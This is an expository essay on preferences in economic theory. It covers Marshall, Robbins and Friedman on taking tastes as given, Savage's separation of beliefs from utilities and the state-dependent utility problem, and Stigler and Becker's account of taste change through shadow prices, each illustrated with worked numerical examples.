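# Exogenous preferences in economic theory and the endogenous-preference critique

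## What does it mean to take preferences as given?

In economics, a preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes. One person may rank tea above coffee, and another may rank a safe thousand pounds above a gamble on three thousand. Most economic models start from such rankings without explaining where they come from, and economists use them to predict how people will act when prices, incomes or information change. Preferences treated this way are called exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the model. Critics reply that schooling, work, markets and past consumption shape what people want, so a model that omits these influences will mispredict behaviour and be a poor basis for judging policy. They want preferences to be endogenous, meaning that the model itself explains them. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because economists have used the word "given" to mean several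 different things.

The standard account of choice combines preferences with beliefs and constraints. Beliefs are the probabilities the agent assigns to possible states of the world. Constraints, such as income, prices, time and skill, limit what the agent can do. In *Endogenous Preferences*, a survey of how economic institutions affect wants, Bowles (1998) uses nearly the same scheme, in which preferences explain a person's actions only in combination with beliefs and capacities. In his example, aversion to pain explains his swallowing a tablet only if he also believes that aspirin relieves pain and that the tablet is an aspirin.

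Preferences, beliefs and constraints jointly produce a choice, so one choice seldom shows which of them explains it. Consider a woman who never buys shares. She could put £1,000 for a year into a fund that would gain £200 in a good year and lose £100 in a bad one. If she thinks the two equally likely, weighs losses and gains equally, and pays no fee, the purchase is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 100 = £50 to her, and she should buy. If she instead puts the chance of a good year at one in four, the value is 50 − 75 = −£25, and her belief explains the refusal. If she accepts the even odds but minds each pound lost as much as three pounds gained, the value is 100 − 150 = −£50, and her preference explains it. If her odds and attitude to loss are as first assumed but the broker charges £60, the value is 50 − 60 = −£10, and a constraint explains it.

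An observer who sees only that she owns no shares cannot tell which of these cases applies. If she buys once the broker waives the fee, the fee was the obstacle. If she still refuses, a long record of good years might persuade her to buy, provided that pessimism was the reason and she trusts the record. The weights in the example serve as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

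"Exogenous" and "endogenous" describe a variable's place in a model. The modeller sets the value of an exogenous variable, while the model determines the value of an endogenous one. The same variable can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another. In a textbook model of the money market, economists take national income and the money supply as given and solve for the interest rate. When they join that model to a model of the goods market, they solve for income too. An economist who calls preferences exogenous is therefore leaving their causes out of the model, without denying that preferences have causes or can change.

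### Where the assumption came from

Bowles traces the habit of taking preferences as given to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to each other. The economist Alfred Marshall made a much more limited assumption in *Principles of Economics* (1890) when he stated the law of diminishing marginal utility, under which each further unit of a thing brings a person less additional benefit than the last. His tea drinker buys ten pounds of tea a year at two shillings a pound, because the tenth pound is only just worth that to him and an eleventh is not. Marshall noted that the law implicitly allows no time for the person's character or tastes to change. It is therefore no exception to the law that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, because over years of listening, he wrote,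 the man is "not the same at the beginning as at the end".

Marshall holds a person's tastes constant only for a moment, to isolate the effect of quantity. He does not claim that tastes stay fixed, since he describes people developing new wants with every step of their progress. He also warns that economists must redraw the list of prices people will pay whenever a change of custom materially alters their desire for a thing. Applying his assumption over a decade therefore requires a further argument.

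In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) took a condition that had applied to one law and made it a limit on the whole discipline. He defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means, which have alternative uses, to serve their ends. The economist accepts those ends, whether noble or base. Robbins imagines a community of sybarites, devoted to gross pleasures, whom a preacher like Savonarola converts to asceticism. He argues that the economist can still analyze the community with the same categories. Demand schedules have moved, so the rent of vineyards falls and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. Robbins treats the community's ends as "given" even though they have changed completely, so he did not use the word to mean constant.

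Robbins left the question of why people value particular things to psychologists, or perhaps physiologists. In the book's second edition, he explained that this was partly a defence against critics who kept saying that economists must rewrite their subject because psychology had changed. He wanted a theory that would survive any change in psychological fashion, and it needed to assume only that people can rank incentives by intensity. But he did not want to exclude mental states altogether. He objected to some contemporaries' proposals to work only with observable market behaviour, because today's prices depend on what people expect prices to be tomorrow. "How can we observe what a man thinks is going to happen?" he asked.

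Robbins borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber the argument that one can study the means to an end without judging whether the end is worth pursuing. In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) argues that this does not carry over to modern theory, which deals with preferences and constraints rather than ends and means. If Robinson Crusoe wants a fence and good fires but has too little wood for both, a list of those two ends does not solve his problem. The economist must also take as given his ranking of whole combinations of fencing, fire and wood used up. Moving from the list to the ranking also requires principles of rational choice, and Mongin suspects that each of them brings in a value judgement.

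Even if Weber's argument succeeds, it gives economists no reason to ignore where wants come from, because declining to judge a want is different from declining to explain it. A historian can explain why the sybarites converted without taking a view on whether they should have.

Milton Friedman wrote that economists treat wants as fixed mainly as a division of labour: "The economist has little to say about the formation of wants", which is the psychologist's subject. He added that this abstraction must be justified by what it clarifies and what it helps predict. Albert and Hahnel quote the passage in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* to dispute it. They accept Friedman's test, but think economists should have much to say about how preferences form, because comparing the welfare that different economic systems deliver depends on it.

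Friedman's division of labour works if psychologists can identify people's wants and nothing in the economist's model then changes them. Albert and Hahnel cite the economist C. C. von Weizsäcker, who described in 1971 where this fails. Some influences on tastes have little to do with economics, but others, such as advertising, other people's consumption and a consumer's own past purchases, are economic variables or depend on them. An economist who ignores their effect on tastes risks false predictions. Friedman's case therefore depends on how much of what forms people's wants is among the variables that economists already study, which is an empirical question that the appeal to a division of labour cannot settle.

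### Why economists keep it

Suppose a man suddenly buys more oranges than usual. Khalil, in the encyclopedia entry *Tastes*, uses this example to show the problem with explaining behaviour by a change in taste. Saying that the man has come to like oranges more would fit any purchase, and it doesn't explain why he changed. An economist who can't use that explanation has to look for cheaper oranges, more expensive apples or news about the health benefits of oranges, and can check each of these. Khalil treats the fading stigma on unmarried couples living together in the same way. He attributes it to the contraceptive pill, the welfare state and women's entry into paid work, rather than to more humane values among Europeans and North Americans. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker built a research programme on the rule that economists should not explain behaviour by changes in taste.

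Assuming fixed preferences is a useful discipline for explaining changes in behavior, but it is not evidence that preferences didn't change. Explanations that rely on this assumption can also be ad hoc, because an economist can attribute a change in orange purchases to an unobserved cost or an unmeasured belief as easily as to a new liking for oranges.

If preferences are fixed, economists can also infer what people want from what they choose. Marshall thought economists could measure desire only indirectly, through the price a person will pay. He describes a tea drinker's full demand as a list: 6 lb a year at 50 pence a pound, 10 lb at 24 pence, 13 lb at 17 pence, and so on. But the market usually shows only one price at a time. To fill in the other entries, the economist has to collect purchases from different years and assume that the buyer's wants did not change.

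Inferring rankings from choices raises the same difficulty. If someone takes A over B on Monday and B over C on Tuesday, economists infer that he would take A over C. If he takes C over A on Wednesday, either his preferences are inconsistent or they have changed. If economists let preferences change freely from day to day, no sequence of choices can count against the theory. The inference also requires stable beliefs. A man who stops buying aspirin may dislike pain as much as ever but have decided that the tablets do not work. Preferences and beliefs must stay stable over the period the data cover, which is a much weaker assumption for a few weeks of supermarket sales than for fifty years of household surveys.

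In welfare analysis, economists mostly judge policies by people's own rankings. Under the Pareto criterion, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. That requires a single ranking for each person. Khalil imagines a monopolist who trains customers to love a product more when it comes in the monopolist's own container. Breaking up the monopoly lowers the price, but customers also lose the container, so the lower price no longer measures their gain.

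Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice, saw a similar problem in comparing methods of social choice. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he assumes that the decision process cannot change individual values. He calls this the standard view in economics, but notes that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had all said it was unrealistic. He concedes that without the assumption, it becomes much harder to say what it means for one method to be preferable to another.

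These uses require different assumptions about preferences, though none requires that wants have no explanation. To explain the oranges by their price, an economist must assume that wants did not change between the two dates. To judge the break-up of the monopoly, the economist must assume that the break-up itself does not change wants; a change from an unrelated cause would be much less of a problem. According to Albert and Hahnel, von Weizsäcker argues similarly that purely exogenous changes in taste leave the theorems on market efficiency essentially intact, and that problems arise when economic variables cause the changes.

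### Exogenous, stable, separable, causally independent

When an economist writes that preferences are given, then, the phrase can stand for any of four claims.

| Claim | What it means | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The modeller sets the preference outside the model and does not explain it | The model derives the preference, for example from schooling or past consumption |
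| Stable | The preference does not change over the period studied, whatever its origin | The ranking at the end of the period differs from the ranking at the start |
| Separable from beliefs | Beliefs and utilities enter the decision formula as distinct factors | The weight on a state of the world depends on how good or bad its outcome is |
| Causally independent | Learning and experience alter beliefs and leave preferences unchanged | An experience changes the ranking of outcomes |

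Exogeneity, stability, causal independence and separability are different properties, and one can hold without another. Exogeneity is a fact about a model, while stability and causal independence are claims about people, and separability concerns the form of the rule by which people decide.

Albert and Hahnel observe that a child who takes piano lessons becomes more likely to prefer classical concerts to rock concerts later in life. Suppose one such child acquires this preference by age twelve and keeps it for life. In a study of ticket sales to adults, the preference is exogenous and stable. In a study of music education, it is endogenous because the lessons explain it, but it is still stable throughout adulthood. Causal independence failed in childhood, when the lessons changed the child's ranking of concerts, but it may hold afterward.

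Robbins's sybarites are the reverse case. Their preferences are exogenous, because he offers no economic account of their conversion, but highly unstable.

A preference can be stable and still depend causally on experience. Marshall's listener might live in a village without an orchestra and rank music low all his life, even though one season of concerts would have changed his ranking. An economist who records forty years of stability in that village has learned little about what would happen if an orchestra arrived. A preference can also be causally independent of experience without being stable. For example, a child's love of very sweet food might fade with age whatever the child learned or went through.

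To illustrate separability, suppose the woman does own shares and then lives through a crash. Before the crash, she saw even odds of gaining £200 or losing £100 and weighed gains and losses equally, so holding the shares was worth £50 to her. Afterwards, she puts the chance of a good year at 0.4 and counts each pound lost three times, which gives 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 3 × 100 = −£100, so she sells. At both dates, the odds and the values are distinct factors in the sum, and anyone who knew them could work out what each contributed. With the new odds alone, the shares would still have been worth 80 − 60 = £20 to her, and she would have kept them. Separability therefore holds, but causal independence fails, because the crash changed both what she expects and how much she minds a loss. Savage's theorem, the classic derivation of probabilities and utilities from choices, concerns the form of such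 a sum, not how its numbers came about.

A different saver might always treat the worst outcome as likelier than the evidence warrants. If the fund's terms change so that it loses money in the years when it used to gain, she inflates the probability of those years instead. The weight she gives a state of the world depends on what she would lose in it, so belief and preference are no longer separate factors in her decision. Even so, her ranking of the outcomes themselves could stay the same whatever she learns.

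Causal independence is the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on how finely the economist describes the outcomes. Bowles remarks that his enjoyment of ice cream may depend on his belief that it does not make him fat. Suppose he finds out that it does, and stops eating it. If the outcomes are "ice cream" and "no ice cream", learning this has reversed his ranking. If they are "ice cream at the same weight", "ice cream and a heavier body" and "no ice cream", his ranking may be the same, with only the probabilities changed. If worrying spoils the taste, the economist can add "ice cream eaten while worrying" to the list. Finer descriptions often preserve causal independence, but if they are fine enough, no experience could ever count as a change of preference. The claim that preferences are causally independent would then explain as little as the remark that the man with the oranges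 has started to like them more.

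## How does decision theory separate what an agent believes from what it wants?

In the shares example, the woman's choice followed from the odds and her attitude to loss. Decision theorists usually have to work backwards from choices, because they can see what someone chooses but not what she expects or how much she cares. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic method in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

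Savage describes a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is one way the world might turn out, an outcome is something that might happen to the agent, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, a farmer might not know whether the season will bring drought or rain. If he buys an insurance policy that costs £40 and pays £100 in a drought, he ends up £60 ahead in a drought and £40 behind in rain. If he buys nothing, he neither gains nor loses in either state.

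The theory starts from the agent's ranking of every possible act, including many that nobody would ever offer him. Savage proved that if this ranking meets certain conditions, which he called postulates, there is a probability p(s) for each state and a utility u(x) for each outcome such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher value of

Σ p(s) u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. (Savage's own version has infinitely many states, and an integral in place of the sum.) As with a temperature scale, only the zero point and the unit of the utilities are arbitrary. The probabilities are unique, provided that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state in which the agent receives it. The separation of beliefs from preferences depends on that proviso.

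### Making utility the same in every state

Several of the postulates concern consistency. The agent must be able to compare any two acts, must not rank acts in a circle, and, when comparing two acts, must ignore any state in which they give the same outcome. With some technical conditions, these postulates are enough to express each act's value as a sum of one term per state. But they don't determine how to split each term into a probability and a utility.

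Savage needed his third and fourth postulates to separate beliefs from desires in a farmer's preferences. Under the third, if the farmer prefers £100 to £50 in general, he must also prefer it in a drought and in rain, except in a condition where he does not care what he gets. Under the fourth, if he prefers a £10 prize that pays in a drought to one that pays in rain, he must make the same choice when the prize is £1,000. Savage could then infer the farmer's beliefs from his bets. If the farmer prefers the prize that pays in a drought, he must think drought is more likely than rain.

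*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) shows how this separation can fail, using a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the two equally likely, and a decision theorist tries to discover this by offering him bets. In one of Baccelli's versions, losing his wife would make Mr Smith cautious, so that x pounds are worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He must choose between a bet that pays £100 if she dies and one that pays £100 if another event occurs, which has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives. He bets on the other event, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the prize is £9, he bets on her death, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 is less than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. His choice changes with the size of the prize although his beliefs do not, which violates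 Savage's fourth postulate. If her death would instead make him an ascetic who regards money as a burden, he would violate the third.

Neither reaction is irrational. Baccelli argues that Savage needs these postulates to make his method of measurement work, but that rational agents need not satisfy them. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that how much people value money depends on their health.

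An agent's bets can misrepresent his beliefs even if he satisfies both postulates. Suppose Mr Smith would value every pound half as much if his wife died. He would still want more money in either state, and his choice of bet would not depend on the prize, so he would satisfy all of Savage's postulates. But he would prefer to bet on her survival, and Savage's method would put his probability of her survival at 2/3 when he thinks it is 1/2. If her death would make him indifferent to money, the method would imply that he thinks she cannot die.

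In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) explains the gap by distinguishing state-independent preferences from state-independent utility. An agent who satisfies the third and fourth postulates has state-independent preferences, so an economist can describe his choices with one utility function that applies in every state. The economist makes a further assumption if he takes this function to capture how much the agent really cares about money in each state. An agent who cares about money more in one state than in another has state-dependent utility.

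### Two farmers who choose alike

Suppose one farmer gives drought a probability of 1/2. A pound is worth twice as much to him in a drought, because he then has to buy fodder. He values an act that pays d pounds in a drought and r pounds in rain at ½ × 2d + ½ × r = d + r/2. A second farmer gives drought a probability of 2/3 and values money equally in both states. He values the same act at ⅔d + ⅓r, which is ⅔ × (d + r/2).

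The second farmer's total is always two-thirds of the first's, so they rank every pair of acts the same way, and an economist could not find a policy on which they disagree. The £40 policy is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first and 40 − 13.3 = 26.7 to the second, and both buy it. At £70, it is worth 30 − 35 = −5 to the first and 20 − 23.3 = −3.3 to the second, and both refuse. Each will pay up to £66.67.

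The same construction works for any number of states. Take an agent with probabilities p(s) and utility u, and choose any positive weight w(s) for each state. Let W be the sum of p(s)w(s) over all the states. Now define new probabilities q(s) = p(s)w(s)/W, which sum to one, and a new utility v(s, x) = u(x)/w(s), which may vary with the state. Then

Σ q(s) v(s, f(s)) = Σ [p(s)w(s)/W] × [u(f(s))/w(s)] = (1/W) Σ p(s) u(f(s)).

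The weights cancel, and the value of every act is divided by the same positive number W, so the ranking does not change. A weight of ½ for drought and 1 for rain turns the second farmer into the first. The products p(s)w(s) are then both ⅓ and W is ⅔, so each state gets a new probability of ½. Dividing the utility of drought money by the drought weight doubles it.

The identification problem is that an agent's choices among acts do not determine which pair of probabilities and utilities is the agent's own. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a general proof of this. An economist can multiply each state's probability by a weight, rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and divide the state's utilities by the same weight without changing how the acts are ranked. The weights can be any positive numbers, so they can produce any probabilities that give every state some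 chance. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that, with finitely many states, an economist could always describe the agent as thinking them all equally likely. If the agent's choices show that he cares what he gets in a state, they do reveal that he gives that state positive probability.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed, with a currency example that Baccelli retells, that an agent's choices do not determine her beliefs even if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose a pound will be worth one dollar if two countries sign a treaty and fifty cents if they don't, and a trader is indifferent between getting £100 if they sign and £100 if they don't. If a pound is worth the same to her either way, she thinks the treaty has an even chance. But the £100 amounts to $100 if they sign and only $50 if they don't. If instead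 a dollar is worth the same to her either way, and she values money in proportion to its amount, then q × 100 = (1 − q) × 50, where q is the probability she gives the treaty, so q = 1/3. A pound and a dollar can't both have constant value when the exchange rate between them differs across the two states. Her choices fit both descriptions, so an economist who assumes constant utility will attribute different beliefs to her depending on whether he records the outcomes in pounds or dollars.

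Karni therefore calls it a convention to assume that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. The postulates do not imply this assumption, and no choice could refute it because it has no consequences for behaviour.

Savage answered by describing the outcomes more finely. "£100 and a drought" and "£100 and rain" are then different outcomes, and the farmer need not value them equally. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all acts, which would now include one that yields "£100 and a drought" in every state, even when it rains. The redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists observe it and want to study it. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious. Tsakas reports that he added that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

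### When the difference matters

An economist who only wants to predict which drought policies the farmers will buy can ignore the problem, since both descriptions give the same predictions. But suppose the government starts supplying free fodder in droughts, so the first farmer no longer has a special need for cash. He will now pay at most £50 for the policy, while the second farmer, who never had that need, will still pay up to £66.67.

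The problem also affects anyone who uses the farmers' beliefs as forecasts. If a grain merchant estimates the chance of drought from what the first farmer will pay for insurance, the merchant will get 2/3, although the farmer's own estimate is 1/2. Tsakas notes that the standard techniques for eliciting beliefs in experiments have the same problem. One of them, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error in the reported probability. The first farmer would do best by reporting 2/3, because he minds a penalty twice as much if there is a drought, even though economists commonly say that such a rule makes honest reporting best for a risk-neutral person.

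This could distort research on motivated beliefs, in which psychologists and economists measure how much people overestimate the chance of outcomes they hope for. Suppose partisans give their own candidate better odds than others do. They may be overconfident, or money may be worth more to them if their candidate wins. Tsakas argues that the usual methods cannot distinguish between these explanations.

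Watching how the farmers react to news would not tell them apart. Suppose both hear a forecast of dry weather that is twice as likely to come before a drought as before rain. By Bayes' rule, the first farmer's probability of drought rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the second's rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Both will now pay up to £80 for the policy.

That calculation assumes causal independence, meaning that the forecast changes the farmers' beliefs but not their utilities. Karni lists this assumption among the five ideas behind a choice-based Bayesian theory, and does not derive it from the agent's choices. Suppose the assumption might be false, and an economist sees the first farmer's limit rise from £66.67 to £80. The farmer may have raised his probability of drought from 1/2 to 2/3. Or he may still think the odds are even, but now value a pound in a drought four times as much as a pound in rain,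 instead of twice as much. After a real experience, the economist needs evidence other than the farmer's insurance purchases to tell which of these happened.

### What extra data would separate them

Some decision theorists respond by giving up the separation. Baccelli describes models that give each outcome in each state a single value, which stands for the product of probability and utility. These models can predict much of the behaviour that interests economists, but they can't be used to find out what the farmer thinks about the weather. Finding that out requires additional data, and theorists have proposed several sources.

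The economist Jacques Drèze used actions that influence events to separate beliefs from desires, an approach he began in his 1958 doctoral dissertation. Suppose a farmer can make crop failure less likely by irrigating, and an economist promises him £100 if the crop fails and some other sum if it succeeds. The promise weakens his incentive to irrigate if the £100 is worth more to him than the other sum, and strengthens it if the £100 is worth less. The economist can vary the other sum until the promise has no effect on that incentive. If that happens at £200, a pound is worth twice as much to the farmer after a failed crop as after a good one. The economist can then infer the farmer's probabilities from his ordinary bets, because she knows how much of each bet's appeal comes from the value of money.

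With more states, the agent needs more ways to alter their probabilities. Drèze gives the example of a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that takes down his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew changes the odds of losing the mast in a storm, but not the odds of the storm itself. If the sailor can also wait for tomorrow's forecast, and the weather office supplies the probabilities of what it will report, he has a second source of variation. With three states he needs both sources, and the two together are enough.

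In general, Drèze requires at least as many sets of probabilities as there are states, none of them a weighted combination of the others. He concedes that this is unlikely in many or most situations. He must also assume that the action does not change what money is worth in a given state. If the farmer irrigates and then resents every further loss because of the work he put in, the method will not correctly separate his beliefs from his preferences.

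A different approach uses hypothetical preferences, in a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that Baccelli explains in detail. The agent ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and an outcome, with the probabilities given. For example, a farmer might compare two lotteries in which drought and rain each have a probability of 1/2. One pays him £100 if there is a drought, and the other pays him some sum if it rains. The first farmer is indifferent when that sum is £200, and the second when it is £100. Since the probabilities are given, these answers depend only on how much the farmers value money in each state. In their real choices, both farmers give drought money twice the weight of rain money. Dividing out their valuations shows that the first farmer considers drought and rain equally likely, while the second considers drought twice as likely as rain.

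This method can also show whether Mr Smith ignores bets on his wife's death because he thinks she cannot die or because he would no longer care about money if she did. In the second case, the method still cannot recover the probability he gives to her death. Within each state, the agent's answers must also give the same rankings as his real choices.

The disadvantage is that hypothetical rankings are not choices, so an economist who asks for them has to trust the answers. Someone can imagine what he would choose if he thought the odds were even, but the theorem also requires him to compare lotteries in which drought has different probabilities. Baccelli argues that no choice corresponds to this comparison, since an agent acts on the beliefs he has and cannot choose between two sets of beliefs.

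Tsakas tries to keep relying on real choices by adding a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a wife is unsure whether her paralysed husband will recover, and money is worth more to her if he does. He enters a drug trial in which she knows he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which he got. Bets on which he got that count only if he recovers therefore reveal her beliefs about the drug in that case, because his health is the same whenever a bet pays. The same is true of bets that count only if he stays paralysed.

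Suppose these bets show that her probability that he had the drug would be 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he does not. Her overall probability that he had the drug must be 0.50, so her probability r that he recovers satisfies 0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50, which gives r = 0.25. Her probability that he took the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since the placebo has a probability of 0.50, her probability that he recovers given the placebo is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The placebo has no effect, so this was also her probability of his recovery before anyone mentioned the trial. Suppose also that she would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An economist who assumed that money was worth the same to her whether or not he recovers would conclude that she thought his chance of recovery was 0.90.

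The dry forecast could serve as a proxy for the farmers. Suppose bets placed before the bureau publishes it show that each farmer expects a dry forecast before 80% of droughts and 40% of rainy seasons. The 80% comes from bets that count only in a drought, and the 40% from bets that count only in rain. The first farmer should then expect a dry forecast in 60% of all seasons, and the second in about 67%. If everyone knows that the bureau forecasts dry weather in 60% of seasons, only the first farmer's beliefs fit that rate.

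Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one they can defend more easily. He has to assume that the wife doesn't care about the drug once she knows her husband's health, that she accepts the stated odds of his receiving it, and that the placebo tells her nothing about his chances. Ordinary choices can't test any of these assumptions. Side effects of the drug would undermine the first, and a placebo effect would undermine the last. If the assumptions seem doubtful, he suggests using a different proxy, such as a gene that is linked to recovery and has a known frequency among men. The only other condition is that the proxy be informative about recovery, with no redundant information when there are more than two states. Choices can test this condition once the first assumption is made.

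Drèze and Tsakas both replace the assumption that a pound has the same value in every state with a weaker one. Drèze assumes that its value within a state does not depend on what the agent did, and Tsakas assumes that it does not depend on the proxy. Baccelli concludes that choices alone never identify the beliefs of an agent who maximises expected utility and cannot influence events. Under some other decision rules, they sometimes can. For example, a very cautious agent might consider a range of probabilities and judge each act by the least favourable one. The probability she uses then varies from act to act, so one fixed set of weights may no longer cancel for all of them. Even there, Baccelli has to assume that an outcome's utility in a given state does not depend on the act that produced it, which he admits is comparable in kind to the assumption it replaces.

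### What this implies about the agent

Savage proved that a certain pattern of choice can be described using probabilities and utilities as distinct factors, but not that the agent makes those choices by consulting two separate things. A third farmer might have a single table that gives one number for each payment in each state, such as 10 for £10 in a drought and 5 for £10 in rain. He adds up the entries for each act and picks the act with the highest total. He will buy and refuse the same policies as the other two, though nothing in his table is an estimate of the chance of drought.

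Real people may still have separate beliefs and wants. The first two farmers disagree about the weather even though their purchases do not show it. Tsakas assumes that people have actual beliefs of this kind, whether or not anyone can measure them. He contrasts this with an older view on which a subjective probability is only a parameter in a model of someone's choices. On that view, there is no further fact about which description of the farmer is correct. The identification problem is compatible with both views, so it cannot settle whether an agent's beliefs are distinct from its wants. The same limit applies to inferring an AI system's goals from its choices.

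A farmer's insurance purchases alone can't show that he keeps what he believes separate from what he wants. If he uses the same estimate of the chance of drought when he advises a stranger, decides whether to dig a well and bets on the forecast, that is some evidence that he has one belief he uses for many purposes. The evidence is stronger if free fodder changes what he will pay for insurance but not what he tells the stranger, because the fodder has then changed how much he needs the money without changing his estimate. But this would not show that the two are causally independent, since a drought next year could still change both.

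## Can apparent changes of taste be explained by prices, incomes and skills?

People usually take the maxim *de gustibus non est disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes") as advice to drop a dispute once it turns out to rest on what each side likes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) instead compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people.

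An economist who follows Stigler and Becker looks for a change in prices or incomes rather than a change in taste, as in the oranges example. They widened what counts as a price to handle cases where this seems hopeless, such as someone coming to love opera while ticket prices stay the same.

### Household commodities and shadow prices

In textbook consumer theory, people get utility from the goods they buy. In Stigler and Becker's model, households combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, called household commodities. For example, a concert ticket, a free evening and a trained ear produce music appreciation. The household's preferences rank commodities such as music appreciation, and its demand for tickets depends on that ranking and on how much appreciation a ticket helps to produce.

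Music appreciation has no market price, but producing it has a cost, called its shadow price. If a listener values an hour of her time at £10 and gets two units of appreciation from it, each unit costs her £5. The shadow price changes if her time becomes more valuable or she becomes a more skilled listener, even if the ticket price stays the same. Stigler and Becker similarly broaden the definition of income to the most money a household could earn if it used all its time and resources to earn it.

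They apply this to Marshall's remark that people who hear a lot of good music come to want more of it. Listening builds consumption capital, a skill that past consumption leaves behind and that makes later hours of listening more productive. The shadow price of appreciation falls, so the listener consumes more of it with the same preferences as before. Their formula for the shadow price at a given age is

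w/MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the listening time that today's appreciation will save her later. A young listener has many years in which to use the skill, so A is large and she has reason to listen partly as an investment. It shrinks towards zero at the end of life.

A small example, which ignores A, shows the mechanism. The listener divides 100 hours between music and everything else. Her utility is √M + √Z, where M is music appreciation and Z is the other commodity. An hour of music produces S units of M, where S is her skill, and an hour of anything else produces one unit of Z. If she spends h hours on music and z on the rest, one more hour adds √S/(2√h) to her utility if she listens and 1/(2√z) if she does something else. Her utility is highest when these are equal, which happens when h/z = S. With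 a skill of 1, she listens for 50 hours. If her skill doubles to 2, she listens for 66⅔ hours, and her appreciation rises from 50 to 133⅓.

More skill does not always increase her listening, because it also reduces the hours she needs to get a given amount of appreciation. The effect on her hours depends on the elasticity of her demand for appreciation, which is the percentage by which the quantity rises when its shadow price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is above one, her hours rise. If her utility is instead −1/M − 1/Z, going short of either commodity is very bad for her, and doubling her skill raises her appreciation from 50 to about 83 but cuts her listening from 50 hours to about 41. Stigler and Becker expected readers to find it surprising that time spent on music is more likely to grow with exposure when demand for appreciation is more elastic.

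*Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* models the same process and finds the same condition. When demand is elastic, consumption may have more than one stable pattern, which could explain why some people become fans and others never do, or why one country drinks tea and another coffee.

In Stigler and Becker's model of heroin use, exposure has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and each use reduces the "euphoric capital" that makes later doses work. Suppose a user with £100 has the second utility function above, with euphoria in place of appreciation, and exposure halves what each pound of heroin produces. Euphoria falls from 50 to about 29, while spending on heroin rises from £50 to about £59. With the first utility function, spending would have fallen to £33. On their account, use grows because demand is insensitive to price, whereas people usually say that addiction causes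 the insensitivity. They call an addiction harmful only because it reduces later productivity, and conclude that an addict who foresaw everything would be worse off if someone stopped him.

### Is it skill or preference?

Another economist might think that the listener's skill never changed and that she came to like music more. He writes her utility as a√h + √z, where a is the weight she puts on hours of music. Her utility is highest when h/z = a². If a rises from 1 to √2, her listening rises from 50 hours to 66⅔, as it did when her skill doubled.

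The match does not depend on the numbers chosen. Since √(2h) = √2 × √h, the two economists have written the same function of hours, so they will make the same predictions whatever happens to ticket prices or her free hours. The two farmers in the previous section posed the same problem, with probability and utility in place of skill and preference. The confusion is worse in the inelastic case, where doubling her skill has the same effect on her choices as halving the weight on music. Someone who saw only her hours might conclude that she was losing interest in music while her skill was improving.

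Other data could separate a change in skill from a change in taste. Economists could test whether listeners recognise themes or can follow several melodies at once, and see whether the hours they spend listening change with their scores. This works best if the skill came from something unrelated to liking music, such as compulsory lessons, though lessons may also teach people to love music. Economists could also give novices a substitute for skill, such as a good commentary. If the commentary lets a novice get as much from an hour of music as an expert does, a novice who lacks only skill should start to divide her time as the expert does. If she still prefers to do something else, that is evidence that she wants music appreciation less, assuming the commentary does not itself change what she wants.

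### Custom, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker argue that custom is compatible with calculation, because people may keep doing what they have always done when circumstances change if making a new decision is costly. For example, a shopper spends £4 worth of time finding the cheapest supplier, who charges £8. If she returns to him without checking, the price she pays rises by one per cent with each purchase. The best number of purchases between searches is about √(2C/(δp)), where C is the cost of a search, p the price and δ the rate of increase. Here it is √(8/0.08) = 10, so she will appear to buy out of habit nine times out of ten.

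They explain in a similar way why older people adapt less than the young to a permanent change, such as rapid economic development. Older people have skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years to benefit from learning new skills. The two generations could therefore have the same preferences and still behave differently.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as an input to production, whereas the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its central function is to create desires. Suppose people buy jewellery for the prestige they think it brings. If they think a necklace brings 10 units, and fur coats and large cars supply prestige at £10 a unit, the necklace sells for £100. If an advertising campaign then persuades buyers that the necklace brings 12 units, it can sell for £120, although they still pay £10 for each unit of prestige.

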